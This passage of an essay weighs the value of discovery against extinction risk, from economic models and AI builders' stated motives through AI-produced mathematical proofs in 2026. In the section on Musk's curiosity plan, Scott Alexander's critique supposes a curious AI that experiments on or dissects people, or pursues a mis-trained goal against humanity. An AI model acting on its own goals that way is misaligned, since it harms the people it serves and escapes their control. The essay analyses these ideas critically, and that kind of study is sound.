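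But science also brings forward what he calls the time of perils, when small groups will be able to design viruses deadlier than any in nature. He assumes that this period begins around 2038, and that a year of science makes it begin a year sooner. A new virus can cross the world in weeks, so the danger may arrive decades before most of the benefits.

Clancy begins with a parent who could delay the time of perils by a year. A year of science would expose both the child and the grandchild to extra danger, but only the grandchild would live late enough to benefit. He estimates that the grandchild's life would be better by 0.125% because of higher income and by 0.261% because of better health. The two descendants share the danger, so science is worth it if the extra yearly chance of death is below

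(0.125% + 0.261%) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.2%

In his fuller models, the limit is between 0.13% and 0.15%.

To estimate the actual danger, he used a forecasting tournament in which 170 people debated existential risks and revised their estimates. About half were superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting near-term events. The others were specialists, but only 14 of them specialized in biological threats.

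| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly chance of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Faster science is harmful if the long-run future is worth more than | 19,000 to 91,000 years of present world welfare | 95 to 470 years of present world welfare |

Both groups' estimates of the extra chance of death are well below the limit. Clancy concludes that, if extinction is left out, a dollar spent on science does about 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

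Extinction changes the answer because it destroys the whole future as well as the people now alive. Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that the world will change so much that past trends stop being a useful guide. His main models can ignore whatever comes after such a change, because a year's pause in science doesn't affect it. Extinction would prevent that later future, so he has to ask how much it is worth (last row of the table). The risk outweighs the benefits of science if the later future is worth even a few good centuries by the experts' figures, or tens of thousands of years of present welfare by the superforecasters'.

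Clancy sides with the superforecasters. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also tended to give lower risks. Those most worried about AI gave natural disasters such as asteroids a probability more than ten times higher than the least worried did, which suggests some people are pessimistic about everything. These are reasons to lean towards the lower figures, but a good record on near-term questions is limited evidence about a kind of attack that has never happened.

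He gives the experts a one-in-four chance of being right. If they are, he thinks there is an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, in which case slowing science wouldn't help, and an even chance that faster science would shorten the time of perils by producing defences. Multiplying the one-in-four chance by the even chances that each of these is false gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

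Clancy admits that the losses in that 6% could outweigh the gains in the other 94%, but he is reluctant to extend his models that far beyond historical experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, much as a government can promote both economic growth and renewable energy. This is sensible advice about funding chemistry or improving peer review, but much less helpful for a project whose knowledge and danger come from the same experiment. Clancy makes an exception for research that makes viruses more dangerous.

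### Growth, longer lives and extinction

Clancy left out the dangers of AI, partly because companies outside academic science drive most of its progress. The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied them directly in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. He asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth.

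In his simpler model, people choose how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. They should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the left side is about 6. The left side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. If the risk were 2% a year, the right side would be 5, which is already less than the left side, so people should never switch the AI on.

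How long they should run it at a 1% risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich the person already is. People should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing cannot rise above a fixed ceiling, however much people consume. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

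In a second model, people face the whole risk at once. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that Jones finds acceptable.

| What AI brings if people survive | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

If wellbeing has a ceiling, unlimited wealth justifies only a little more risk than rapid growth does. Halving the death rate justifies much more risk, because longer lives offset the chance of dying. So the case for taking large risks depends more on medicine than on wealth.

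Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% to illustrate the model. He also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the AI is safer. In the second model, people who refuse the AI have the same death rate forever, which assumes that nobody ever finds another way to cure cancer. This assumption matters most when he gives future generations much more weight. With unlimited consumption and half the death rate, the acceptable risk then rises above 90%, largely because all those generations would otherwise miss out on longer lives. If doctors could achieve the same gains a century later without AI, the figure would be far lower.

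### Getting through the dangerous period

Jones treats refusing the technology as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that a world that stops developing may already be dangerous. If nothing ever reduces the yearly risk, catastrophe is eventually certain. At a constant 0.1% risk per year, for example, the world has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000.

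They first suppose that the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity can then survive in the long run only if later technology makes the world safer. Faster progress may raise the risk this year, but it lowers the total risk because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage on the way.

They also give a reason to expect the later stages to be safer. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they become willing to pay more for safety. Risk may then rise and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Pollution has followed this pattern in some countries as they grew richer.

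In the main example, technology grows by 2% a year, the people in charge discount the future by 2% a year, and γ is 1.5. The risk of catastrophe is now 0.1% a year and begins to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Because this gain is small, it can justify only a limited risk. In their example, if a new machine moved humanity ten years ahead, someone who cared only about survival should accept at most about a 1.1% chance that the machine itself would kill everyone.

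The result also depends on safety measures advancing along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology speeds up but safety measures don't, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Their optimistic curve requires someone to choose good safety policies for the whole world. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent this. Rival countries might fail to coordinate, for example, if each feared falling behind.

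Faster progress may also do nothing to reduce the danger of creating a new technology. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) explains Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, and step risks, which come from a single event such as building the first superintelligence. If people crossing a minefield are being shot at, they can reduce the state risk of being hit by hurrying. But if the mines are the only danger, running makes no step safer, and they would be safe if they stayed where they were. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if every new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, while never doing them lowers it.

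The 2025 revision, *Existential Risk and Growth*, concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high. That is a good argument against stopping all progress, but it doesn't show that any particular dangerous project should go ahead.

### Deutsch and the dangers nobody foresees

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that precaution can be reckless. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can take precautions only against dangers they know about, and that they will need knowledge and wealth to respond quickly to the others. He concludes that a civilization that stops learning will sooner or later meet a problem it can't solve. He suggests that some early humans died of cold while surrounded by the materials for a fire, because they didn't know how to light one.

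Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about stagnation supports his conclusion that standing still is fatal in the long run, but how urgently we need to learn more depends on how soon the surprises are likely to come.

Natural disasters give little reason to hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of driving humans extinct in any year, based on how long humans and other mammals have survived. The estimate covers even natural dangers that nobody has thought of, since those would also have wiped out species. McAleese estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would add about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk and might remove one percentage point of risk from AI. The second figure is a rough guess, but even a thousandth of it would be larger than the first.

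Deutsch's argument is more persuasive about dangers that people have already made possible. If terrorists will soon be able to design viruses with published methods, stopping biology now would leave everyone else without new vaccines. Clancy gives some evidence that scientists respond quickly to such threats. American funding for infectious disease research grew sharply after AIDS appeared, and about 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 were related to Covid-19. Faster science could make people safer if research shortens the time of perils.

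But new knowledge can't protect anyone from an experiment that kills everyone before they can use it. Deutsch's argument supports getting better at solving problems, and it may favour working on vaccines before viruses, or on ways of controlling a machine before building it. He could reply, like Baltimore, that nobody can predict where research will lead, but then people running a dangerous project can't count on its results to protect anyone.

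His argument also concerns knowledge only as a means of survival.

### Adding the value of understanding

Clancy counts health and income, Jones counts consumption and length of life, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner count consumption and survival. None of them includes the value of knowledge for its own sake. Clancy says most of science's benefits come from a better understanding of the world, but he counts that understanding only because it leads to useful technology.

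It is easy to add understanding to his example of the parent. Suppose that what the grandchild understands because of an extra year of science is worth as much, for its own sake, as the extra income. The acceptable yearly chance of death then rises from about 0.19% to

(0.125% + 0.261% + 0.125%) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.26%

This would barely change Clancy's conclusion, because both groups' forecasts were already far below the limit. It also would not settle the question of extinction, because extinction would prevent all later understanding too.

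The danger is harder to justify by understanding alone, without counting gains in health and income. With eight billion people alive, one more year at the superforecasters' risk of extinction means about 12,800 expected deaths. Kent guessed that most people would accept fewer than ten deaths for everything physicists might learn from RHIC. People learn far more from a year of all the world's science than from one collider, but to justify the danger by understanding alone, they would have to value what they learn in that year more than a thousand times as much.

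Jones's reasoning about ceilings applies to knowledge too. Suppose that the future is worth 100 with the understanding people can reach safely, and 105 with a completed science that only a dangerous machine could provide. The highest acceptable risk is then

1 − (100 ÷ 105) ≈ 4.8%

If the value of understanding has no upper limit, neither does the second number, and a defender of the machine could justify almost any risk short of certain extinction. If that value has a limit, as Knutzen thinks, the defender has to say how much better the future would be if science were complete.

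## Appeals to discovery by the builders of AI, 2015 to 2026

People who build advanced AI often mention discovery when they explain their work, but they value it for different reasons. Some researchers simply find the prospect exciting. Some companies want discoveries because they lead to cures and wealth, and one says its purpose is to understand the universe. Hardly any say how much risk discovery would justify.

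### A discovery too sweet to give up

Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, while most of his field preferred other methods. In 2015 he gave the keynote speech at a Royal Society meeting in London and afterwards talked with Nick Bostrom. Khatchadourian, who was standing nearby, reported the conversation in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015). Hinton said that he expected AI no sooner than 2070 and that political systems would use it to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

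Hinton contrasted this answer with the usual arguments, so he was explaining his motive rather than justifying his work. He wanted the discovery even though he expected people to misuse it, which is weak evidence for the first premise of the discovery argument, that understanding is valuable for its own sake. But Bergström suspected that scientists typically want to be the ones who find the answer. If that was what Hinton found sweet, we can learn little from his remark about what the discovery was worth to anyone else.

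Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to answer questions about these dangers by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark, and the newspaper reported that he no longer did. Instead, he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. *Are We Doomed?* (Galchen, 2024) describes a lecture he gave to a University of Chicago class in January 2024. Hinton, then 76, joked that he had timed his life perfectly because he would "die before the end". *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (Wright, 2026) portrays him as having some hope for humanity, but only if people accept that catastrophe, even extinction, is a real prospect.

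In 2015 he already doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine, and compared the attempt to a child trying to control its parents. He later changed his mind mainly about how soon such machines would arrive. The attraction of discovery was enough to keep him working while the danger seemed at least half a century away, because a danger that distant is much easier to accept than one to people now alive.

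### Discovery as a means

Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the same meeting. He called the company an Apollo programme that would first "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Khatchadourian reports that Hassabis hoped to build artificial scientists that would help with climate change, disease and poverty.

This is a justification, and it supports the premise that AI would greatly advance knowledge. But here the advance in knowledge matters because of the problems it would solve. If someone found by luck a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, Hassabis's case for using AI on climate change would be weaker, even though people would understand the climate no better.

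Solving intelligence, Hassabis's first step, could mean understanding what intelligence is or building a machine that has it. DeepMind's early system learned to play Atari games with no instruction except to improve its score, and in a boxing game it learned to pin its opponent down. Its designers could build it without knowing how it chose its punches. The inner workings of neural networks are still hard to understand, as Wright points out, so a company could build intelligence without learning what Hassabis said he wanted to know.

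Hassabis has also said in interviews that he wants AI to help him understand the nature of reality, so he values discovery for its own sake too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said that a somewhat slower pace would be better because society needed time to get this right, though slowing down would require coordination. A slower pace is consistent with both of his aims. Waiting would delay cures, but the benefit may outweigh that loss if the extra time makes the technology safer.

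Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for speed more directly in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, and called the result a "compressed 21st century". He expected this progress to bring reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious disease, the end of most cancer and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. In January 2026 he published a companion essay on the dangers, including AI systems that escape human control and terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

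The word "compressed" implies that human biologists would eventually have made the same progress. Suppose they would have cured a certain cancer in 2100 and AI lets them cure it in 2035. Everyone who would have died of it in those 65 years benefits, which is a powerful reason to hurry. But people would have understood the cancer by 2100 anyway, so AI only gives them that understanding sooner. Amodei's forecast supports the premise about a great advance, but nearly all the value he attaches to that advance is instrumental.

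The case for the American government's Genesis Mission relies even more on practical benefits. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to use them to train AI models for science and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its stated goals were faster discovery, national security, energy dominance, a more productive workforce and a better return on public spending on research.

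The order offers a justification based on one country's collective purpose. A farmer in Kenya might share in humanity's effort to understand nature, but she has no obvious stake in American energy dominance. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also fits the order in a way its drafters may not have intended, because Oppenheimer thought that project had produced little fundamental discovery, and its sponsors had never wanted it for that purpose.

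### Understanding as a company's purpose

Elon Musk's company xAI comes closer to the pure form of the discovery argument. Metz and McBride (2023) reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* that its mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Two days after the launch, Musk said he planned to build an artificial general intelligence with that overarching purpose (Fortune, 2023). By May 2024, the company said on its website that it wanted to advance "our collective understanding of the universe" (DW, *AI Lexicon*, 2024). Taken literally, these statements present understanding as an end and as a collective purpose, the first two premises of the discovery argument.

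Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. In the announcement, he described a plan to make "a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (quoted in Wang and Roulette, *SpaceX acquires xAI as Elon Musk looks to unify ambitions*). The aim of understanding the universe also appears in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors dated 1 June, alongside the aims of making life multiplanetary and extending the light of consciousness to the stars.

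The same document only weakly supports the premise that the company's AI would greatly advance understanding. SpaceX describes its model, Grok, as truth-seeking, and says its goal is to explain what the universe appears to be doing "as accurately as current knowledge allows". An encyclopedia could meet that standard, because describing current knowledge accurately doesn't add to it. As evidence of Grok's scientific reasoning, SpaceX cites its score on GPQA Diamond. Experts wrote and checked the questions in that test, so a model can answer all of them correctly without discovering anything new. AI did make major discoveries in mathematics in 2026, but this score would not have shown that AI was capable of them.

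It is also unclear who is supposed to understand the universe. SpaceX tells investors that Musk's mission is to enable humanity to understand it, but a sentient sun might understand it while nobody on Earth could follow. On its undated web page *Understand the Universe*, SpaceXAI says that it builds AI to advance human "comprehension and capabilities". Oppenheimer similarly joined knowledge and power in 1945. The company also describes its mission as building tools that help researchers solve complex challenges and develop new technologies, so even SpaceXAI doesn't rely on the value of understanding alone.

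A mission statement gives an aim, but not the amount of risk that the aim justifies. When Musk defends the decision to build, he talks about his rivals. In the 2023 discussion that launched xAI, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He gave much the same answer to the biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026, in an interview that Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) presents in Chinese. He said that the threat to human existence remains, but that no individual can stop the race, so one can either watch or take part and try to steer it.

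By his own account in 2023, Musk would have stopped building AI if he could have stopped everyone else. His mission supplies the discovery argument's premises about value, but his case for building now depends on a claim about competitors, which would be just as strong if his company had no interest in discovery. According to Mediafax's *Elon Musk*, he told The Economist in July 2026 that the risk was not zero and that he preferred to look on the bright side. In The Business Times' *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?*, The Economist's editors call it a paradox that he is eagerly helping to create a technology that he says will leave everyone, including him, powerless, perhaps within five years.

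### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was spending a year at OpenAI as a visiting safety researcher when he wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. In it, he considered why he wanted large language models to be part of the world, and decided that a central part of the answer was curiosity and wonder.

He then defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that "we should all learn the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions", as far as those questions have answers. The name refers to the scholar in German legend who makes a bargain with the devil for knowledge. He confessed that his own parameter might be as high as 2%. His examples of the questions included the true quantum theory of gravity, what came before the Big Bang, the mysteries of consciousness, why there is anything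 at all, and how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

The 2% is the risk of extinction he would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers, and he doesn't mention cures or wealth. People sometimes misreport it as the risk he would tolerate in general, or in exchange for everything AI might bring. He added that he wouldn't want the answers if the whole human race were to be wiped out immediately afterwards. The Faust parameter is therefore close to a direct measure of how much he values understanding for its own sake, though some of the answers would surely have practical uses.

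Other readers took the 2% as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he pointed out that he had never said so, then gave an estimate of the danger that was also about 2%.

| Question | Aaronson's answer in 2023 |
|---|---|
| What chance of existential catastrophe would he accept for the answers? | Perhaps as high as 2% |
| How likely is the race to build generative AI to play a central part in causing human extinction? | About 2% |
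| How likely is it to play a central part in saving humanity? | About 2%, or maybe more |
| How likely is an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century? | Far more than 2% |

A limit of 2% implies a very high value for the answers. Let *G* be the value of learning them and *L* the value of everything that a catastrophe would destroy. For someone who goes by expected value, the gamble breaks even when

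0.98 × *G* = 0.02 × *L*

so *G* is about 1/49 of *L*. Such a person thinks that learning the answers is worth about a forty-ninth of all human lives and everything people might achieve in future. If the catastrophe is extinction, a 2% chance of it also means 160 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. Kent guessed that most people would accept fewer than ten for what RHIC could teach them. Humanity's greatest questions are far more important than one collider's results, but it is hard to believe they are 16 million times more important.

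The bargain is also better than any that AI companies can offer, because the devil is certain to provide the answers. If an AI had only a 50% chance of producing them, the same person's limit would fall to about 1%. The definition also doesn't say what happens to people who refuse. If they would find most of the answers themselves within a few centuries, their limit for getting them early should be much lower.

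A commenter on Aaronson's post argued that he couldn't consistently accept at most a 2% risk and still favour AI, since nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below about 30%. If that estimate was right, Aaronson's limit would count strongly against building AI. Aaronson's own estimate of the danger was about equal to the most he might accept, which left no margin for error. He also had reasons other than curiosity to favour going ahead with "extreme caution", such as the chance that AI might save humanity.

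### One person's number and everyone's risk

Aaronson was reporting the risk he would accept, and he is entitled to that preference, but the catastrophe would also kill people who have a different one. If the world had only five people, with Faust parameters of 2%, 1%, 0.1%, zero and zero, the average would be 0.62%, the median would be 0.1%, and the highest risk acceptable to all of them would be zero. Someone has to choose which of these figures to use as the limit. That choice is about fairness, and knowing one person's parameter precisely doesn't help much in making it.

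Doctors need the consent of every patient before a dangerous experiment on a group, and the same rule would require the consent of all five. Applied to everyone on Earth, that rule would let one person block any risk, including the tiny risks that people impose on one another by driving. A majority vote would avoid this, but it would let a curious majority gamble with the lives of the others.

The five people also wouldn't benefit equally. A quantum theory of gravity would thrill a professor who has spent his life around such questions, but a farmer might receive several pages of equations she can't read. Aaronson's condition that everyone learn the answers would require an enormous amount of teaching as well as a very clever machine. Without the teaching, his figure would measure what the answers are worth to people like him.

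He considered a version of this complaint, that nobody had given AI companies the right to release their models on an unsuspecting world. He replied that nobody had given earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, cars or the internet either, and asked what right anyone had to take the models away now. This is a reasonable defence of the chatbots of 2023. He thought they had killed nobody, and that wonder should outweigh fear until they did at least a small fraction of the harm people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He was giving a justification as well as describing a motive.

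But the argument from printing doesn't apply to a machine that might kill everyone. Printers didn't ask the public to accept a 2% chance of extinction, and people can't wait for the first deaths to find out whether such a machine is dangerous. Aaronson's figure shows that a thoughtful person can value understanding enormously, but it is one person's answer and can't represent the views of the other eight billion people.

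He also suggested that the danger and the discoveries would come together, because a language model clever enough to be terrifying would surely be clever enough to prove deep theorems. This supports the premise about a great advance. However, a model might be able to help a terrorist design a virus years before it could explain the Big Bang, and a model that knew the answers to such questions might withhold them.

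### Would a curious machine spare people?

Musk has another argument about discovery, based on the machine's own curiosity. In 2023 he proposed making AI "maximally curious" and devoted to the truth. He thought an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them, just as the Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

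Musk has repeatedly said that a maximally curious AI would be the safest kind. He called this idea the best thing he could come up with for AI safety, and The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* quotes a video in which he describes it as his intuition. The idea supports the premise that the advance is worth the risk because, if it worked, the pursuit of discovery would protect people as well as endanger them.

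Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He agreed that it would be admirable for an AI to want to understand the universe, but denied that this would make it safe. He gave the example of fruit flies, which many scientists are curious about and which rarely fare well as a result.

Alexander argued that an AI could find people interesting to study without treating them well. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and might make half of humanity miserable to compare the two. It might also lose interest. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments, such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Even an AI that never tired of people might learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand of them and simulating the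 rest. Alexander joked that it would eventually take the Earth apart to build a really big particle accelerator.

The joke also shows a problem with the strongest version of the discovery argument. A machine that valued knowledge above everything would treat people the way a physicist would if he thought discovery justified any danger to bystanders. In Heather Douglas's example, a parent who refuses to hand over a child for a chemical test is protecting the child from this kind of curiosity.

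Alexander also doubted that anyone could build a maximally curious AI. Developers shape a model by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, but different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. An AI rewarded for seeming curious might uncover lost Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune because it loves exploring, as its developers hoped. But it might do the same things because it wants to be certain of the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Alexander admitted that every AI company has this problem, but he thought that narrowly missing the intended goal would have unusually nasty results when that goal was curiosity.

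He therefore recommended teaching AI to follow orders first. The owner of an obedient AI can order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it starts cutting people open, but an AI that cares only about its own questions might not stop. Musk's plan doesn't resolve his worry about whose morality to use either, because he would still be choosing the AI's goal for everyone, and he couldn't take the choice back. An obedient AI is also dangerous, since its owner may give terrible orders, but other people at least know how to restrain an owner.

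A defender of Musk could reply that people are not like fruit flies, because a civilization keeps producing things nobody could have predicted, and an observer has to let it continue to find out what it will do next. Jane Goodall watched chimpanzees in the forest at Gombe and learned that they make tools, which she could not have learned by dissecting one. Musk's comments to Isaacson lend some support to this argument. In Huxiu's version, he expects a superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them.

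This is a better argument than the claim that people are merely interesting, but the comparison with chimpanzees isn't comforting. Human curiosity about chimpanzees led to reserves, but also to laboratories where scientists infected them with hepatitis. Wild chimpanzees are endangered largely because people hunt them and clear their forests, and most of those people aren't thinking about chimpanzee behaviour. A machine could likewise find humanity fascinating and still want the land for something else. Even in a well-run reserve, the animals don't choose the boundaries. A careful observer might also watch a war or an epidemic without helping, because intervening would spoil the data.

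The best reply to Alexander is an argument that Aaronson had made several months before Musk announced his plan. It doesn't assume that people will survive because they are interesting. Aaronson doubts that great intelligence can easily be combined with every possible goal. Education has made people better at getting what they want, but he thinks it has also improved their goals, widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. He argues that an AI that sought the truth would study moral philosophy more thoroughly than any human has, and might come to see that people matter whether or not they are interesting.

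Aaronson allowed that a brilliant machine might still care only about making paperclips, but he thought such a machine would take some effort to produce. His evidence comes from people, who usually have some sympathy for others before they are educated. Nobody knows whether learning would lead a mind that started without sympathy to care about others. Researchers who know a great deal about pain in mice still experiment on them, and a machine could likewise fully understand why people object to an experiment and still carry it out.

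## When machines make the discoveries: achievement and understanding, 2021 to 2026

When Aaronson defined the Faust parameter in 2023, he described a bargain in which everyone would learn the answers to a list of questions, including how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone would ever understand the proof. If nobody does, people would get only part of what the bargain offered.

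A discovery can be good in at least four ways. People come to know a truth, somebody understands why it is true, finding it is an achievement for someone, and humanity shares in it because others can learn it and build on it. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s was good in all four ways. He had worked on the problem for years, he could explain his proof to other specialists, and they soon extended his methods. A discovery made by AI can be good in some of these ways but not others.

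### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company posed about 4,000 problems, and a typical result took about three hours of computing. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Many came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so people could be sure a theorem was true before anyone had followed the argument.

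The best-documented case is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson (2026) followed for several weeks in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and earlier posts. The problem starts with a long list of equations, each giving the difference between two unknown numbers on a clock with *p* hours. Some choice of numbers satisfies 99% of the equations. According to the conjecture, if the clock is large enough, finding numbers that satisfy even 1% is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing it would also solve a huge class of problems that most experts believe have no fast solution.

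The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the night of the release she couldn't read the manuscript without AI help, and she called its central construction "alien craziness". By the end of the month she had studied the proof with Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and with other colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and had given two talks on it. She could now offer other theorists a "mental map" of the argument and had picked out some smaller tricks that might be useful elsewhere.

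So mathematicians understood the proof within weeks, but this was a famous problem with a devoted group of specialists. Most of the other manuscripts had no specialist like Moshkovitz ready to work through them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who looked up a favourite problem and found the paper unintelligible. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

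Anthropic released a similar result differently. Its model supplied the crucial idea for faster solutions to two classic problems in computer science, and the company offered to pay Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to write and announce a readable version. Aaronson sees drawbacks in both methods. OpenAI's method starts a race to explain messy proofs, which may be thankless work, and Anthropic's lets a private company choose which mathematicians explain its model's results. But Anthropic's method gave people a readable proof from the start, whereas OpenAI's left them to produce one themselves, so how much understanding AI brings depends partly on how its owners publish the results.

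### Ideas from a machine, explanations from people

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of towns. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Their method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades. In a statement that Aaronson quoted on his blog that week, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

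This discovery is unusually pure, in that people gained hardly any new power from it but learned something they had wanted to know. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they proved was as fast as any method could be, up to a constant factor, although they couldn't say how fast that was. The new result implies that their method runs in linear time, and people have a paper that explains it.

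A discovery can also be published without anyone noticing it. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, OpenAI published a long proof on 24 November about how quickly computers can multiply grids of numbers. Two researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one of the proof's intermediate steps answered a different question, open since the early 1970s. The step shows that the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the length of the list. OpenAI hadn't mentioned this, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed.

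Teams of hobbyists on the website decomp.dev spent years recovering something that other people had once known, the source code of old video games. Programmers write a game in source code, which people can read, and software turns it into machine code, which is very hard to read. The volunteers worked backwards from the machine code. This work suits AI agents because a computer can automatically compare the result with the original. 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the site announced on 15 October 2026 that it would close, saying that AI had broken the community side of the work.

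| Case | Truth known | Someone understands it | A person achieved it | Other people share in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the October manuscripts, at release | Yes, where a computer had checked the proof | Hardly anyone | No, apart from building the model | Anyone could download them, but few could follow them |
| Unique Games proof, four weeks later | Yes | Several specialists | They achieved the explanation | Yes, through talks and discussion |
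| Minimum spanning tree paper | Yes | Its authors and expert readers | They achieved the checking and simplifying | Yes |
| Duplicate-checking result, before anyone noticed it | Arguably not | Apparently nobody | No | No |
| Game code rebuilt by AI | Yes | Perhaps nobody | Much less than before | People can share the code, but a community has closed |

### What Thurston wanted from a proof

In 1994 the American mathematician William Thurston published *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought it was better to start by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics than by asking how they prove theorems, which he considered misleading. People new to computers, he wrote, might print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then realize that they wanted to understand something about primes rather than have a list of them.

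Thurston saw the dispute over the four-colour theorem in the same way. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked far more cases than a person could. Thurston believed that mathematicians objected because they still wanted a proof a person could understand, and that their objections had little to do with doubt about whether the theorem was true.

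He also had evidence from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians left the subject, partly because they heard that he was leaving little to prove. Thurston thought plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers had given results without explaining the way of thinking behind them. When he moved to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into sharing his ideas, and many people joined him.

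An AI that proves hundreds of theorems in a month could use up the open problems in many subjects at once. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, suggested that the October release had wiped out the entire research programmes of many early-career researchers. It also reports the fear that nobody will be able to build on results without knowing how the model reached them. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had already signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, says that the product of mathematical work is human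 understanding and that theorems were always a by-product.

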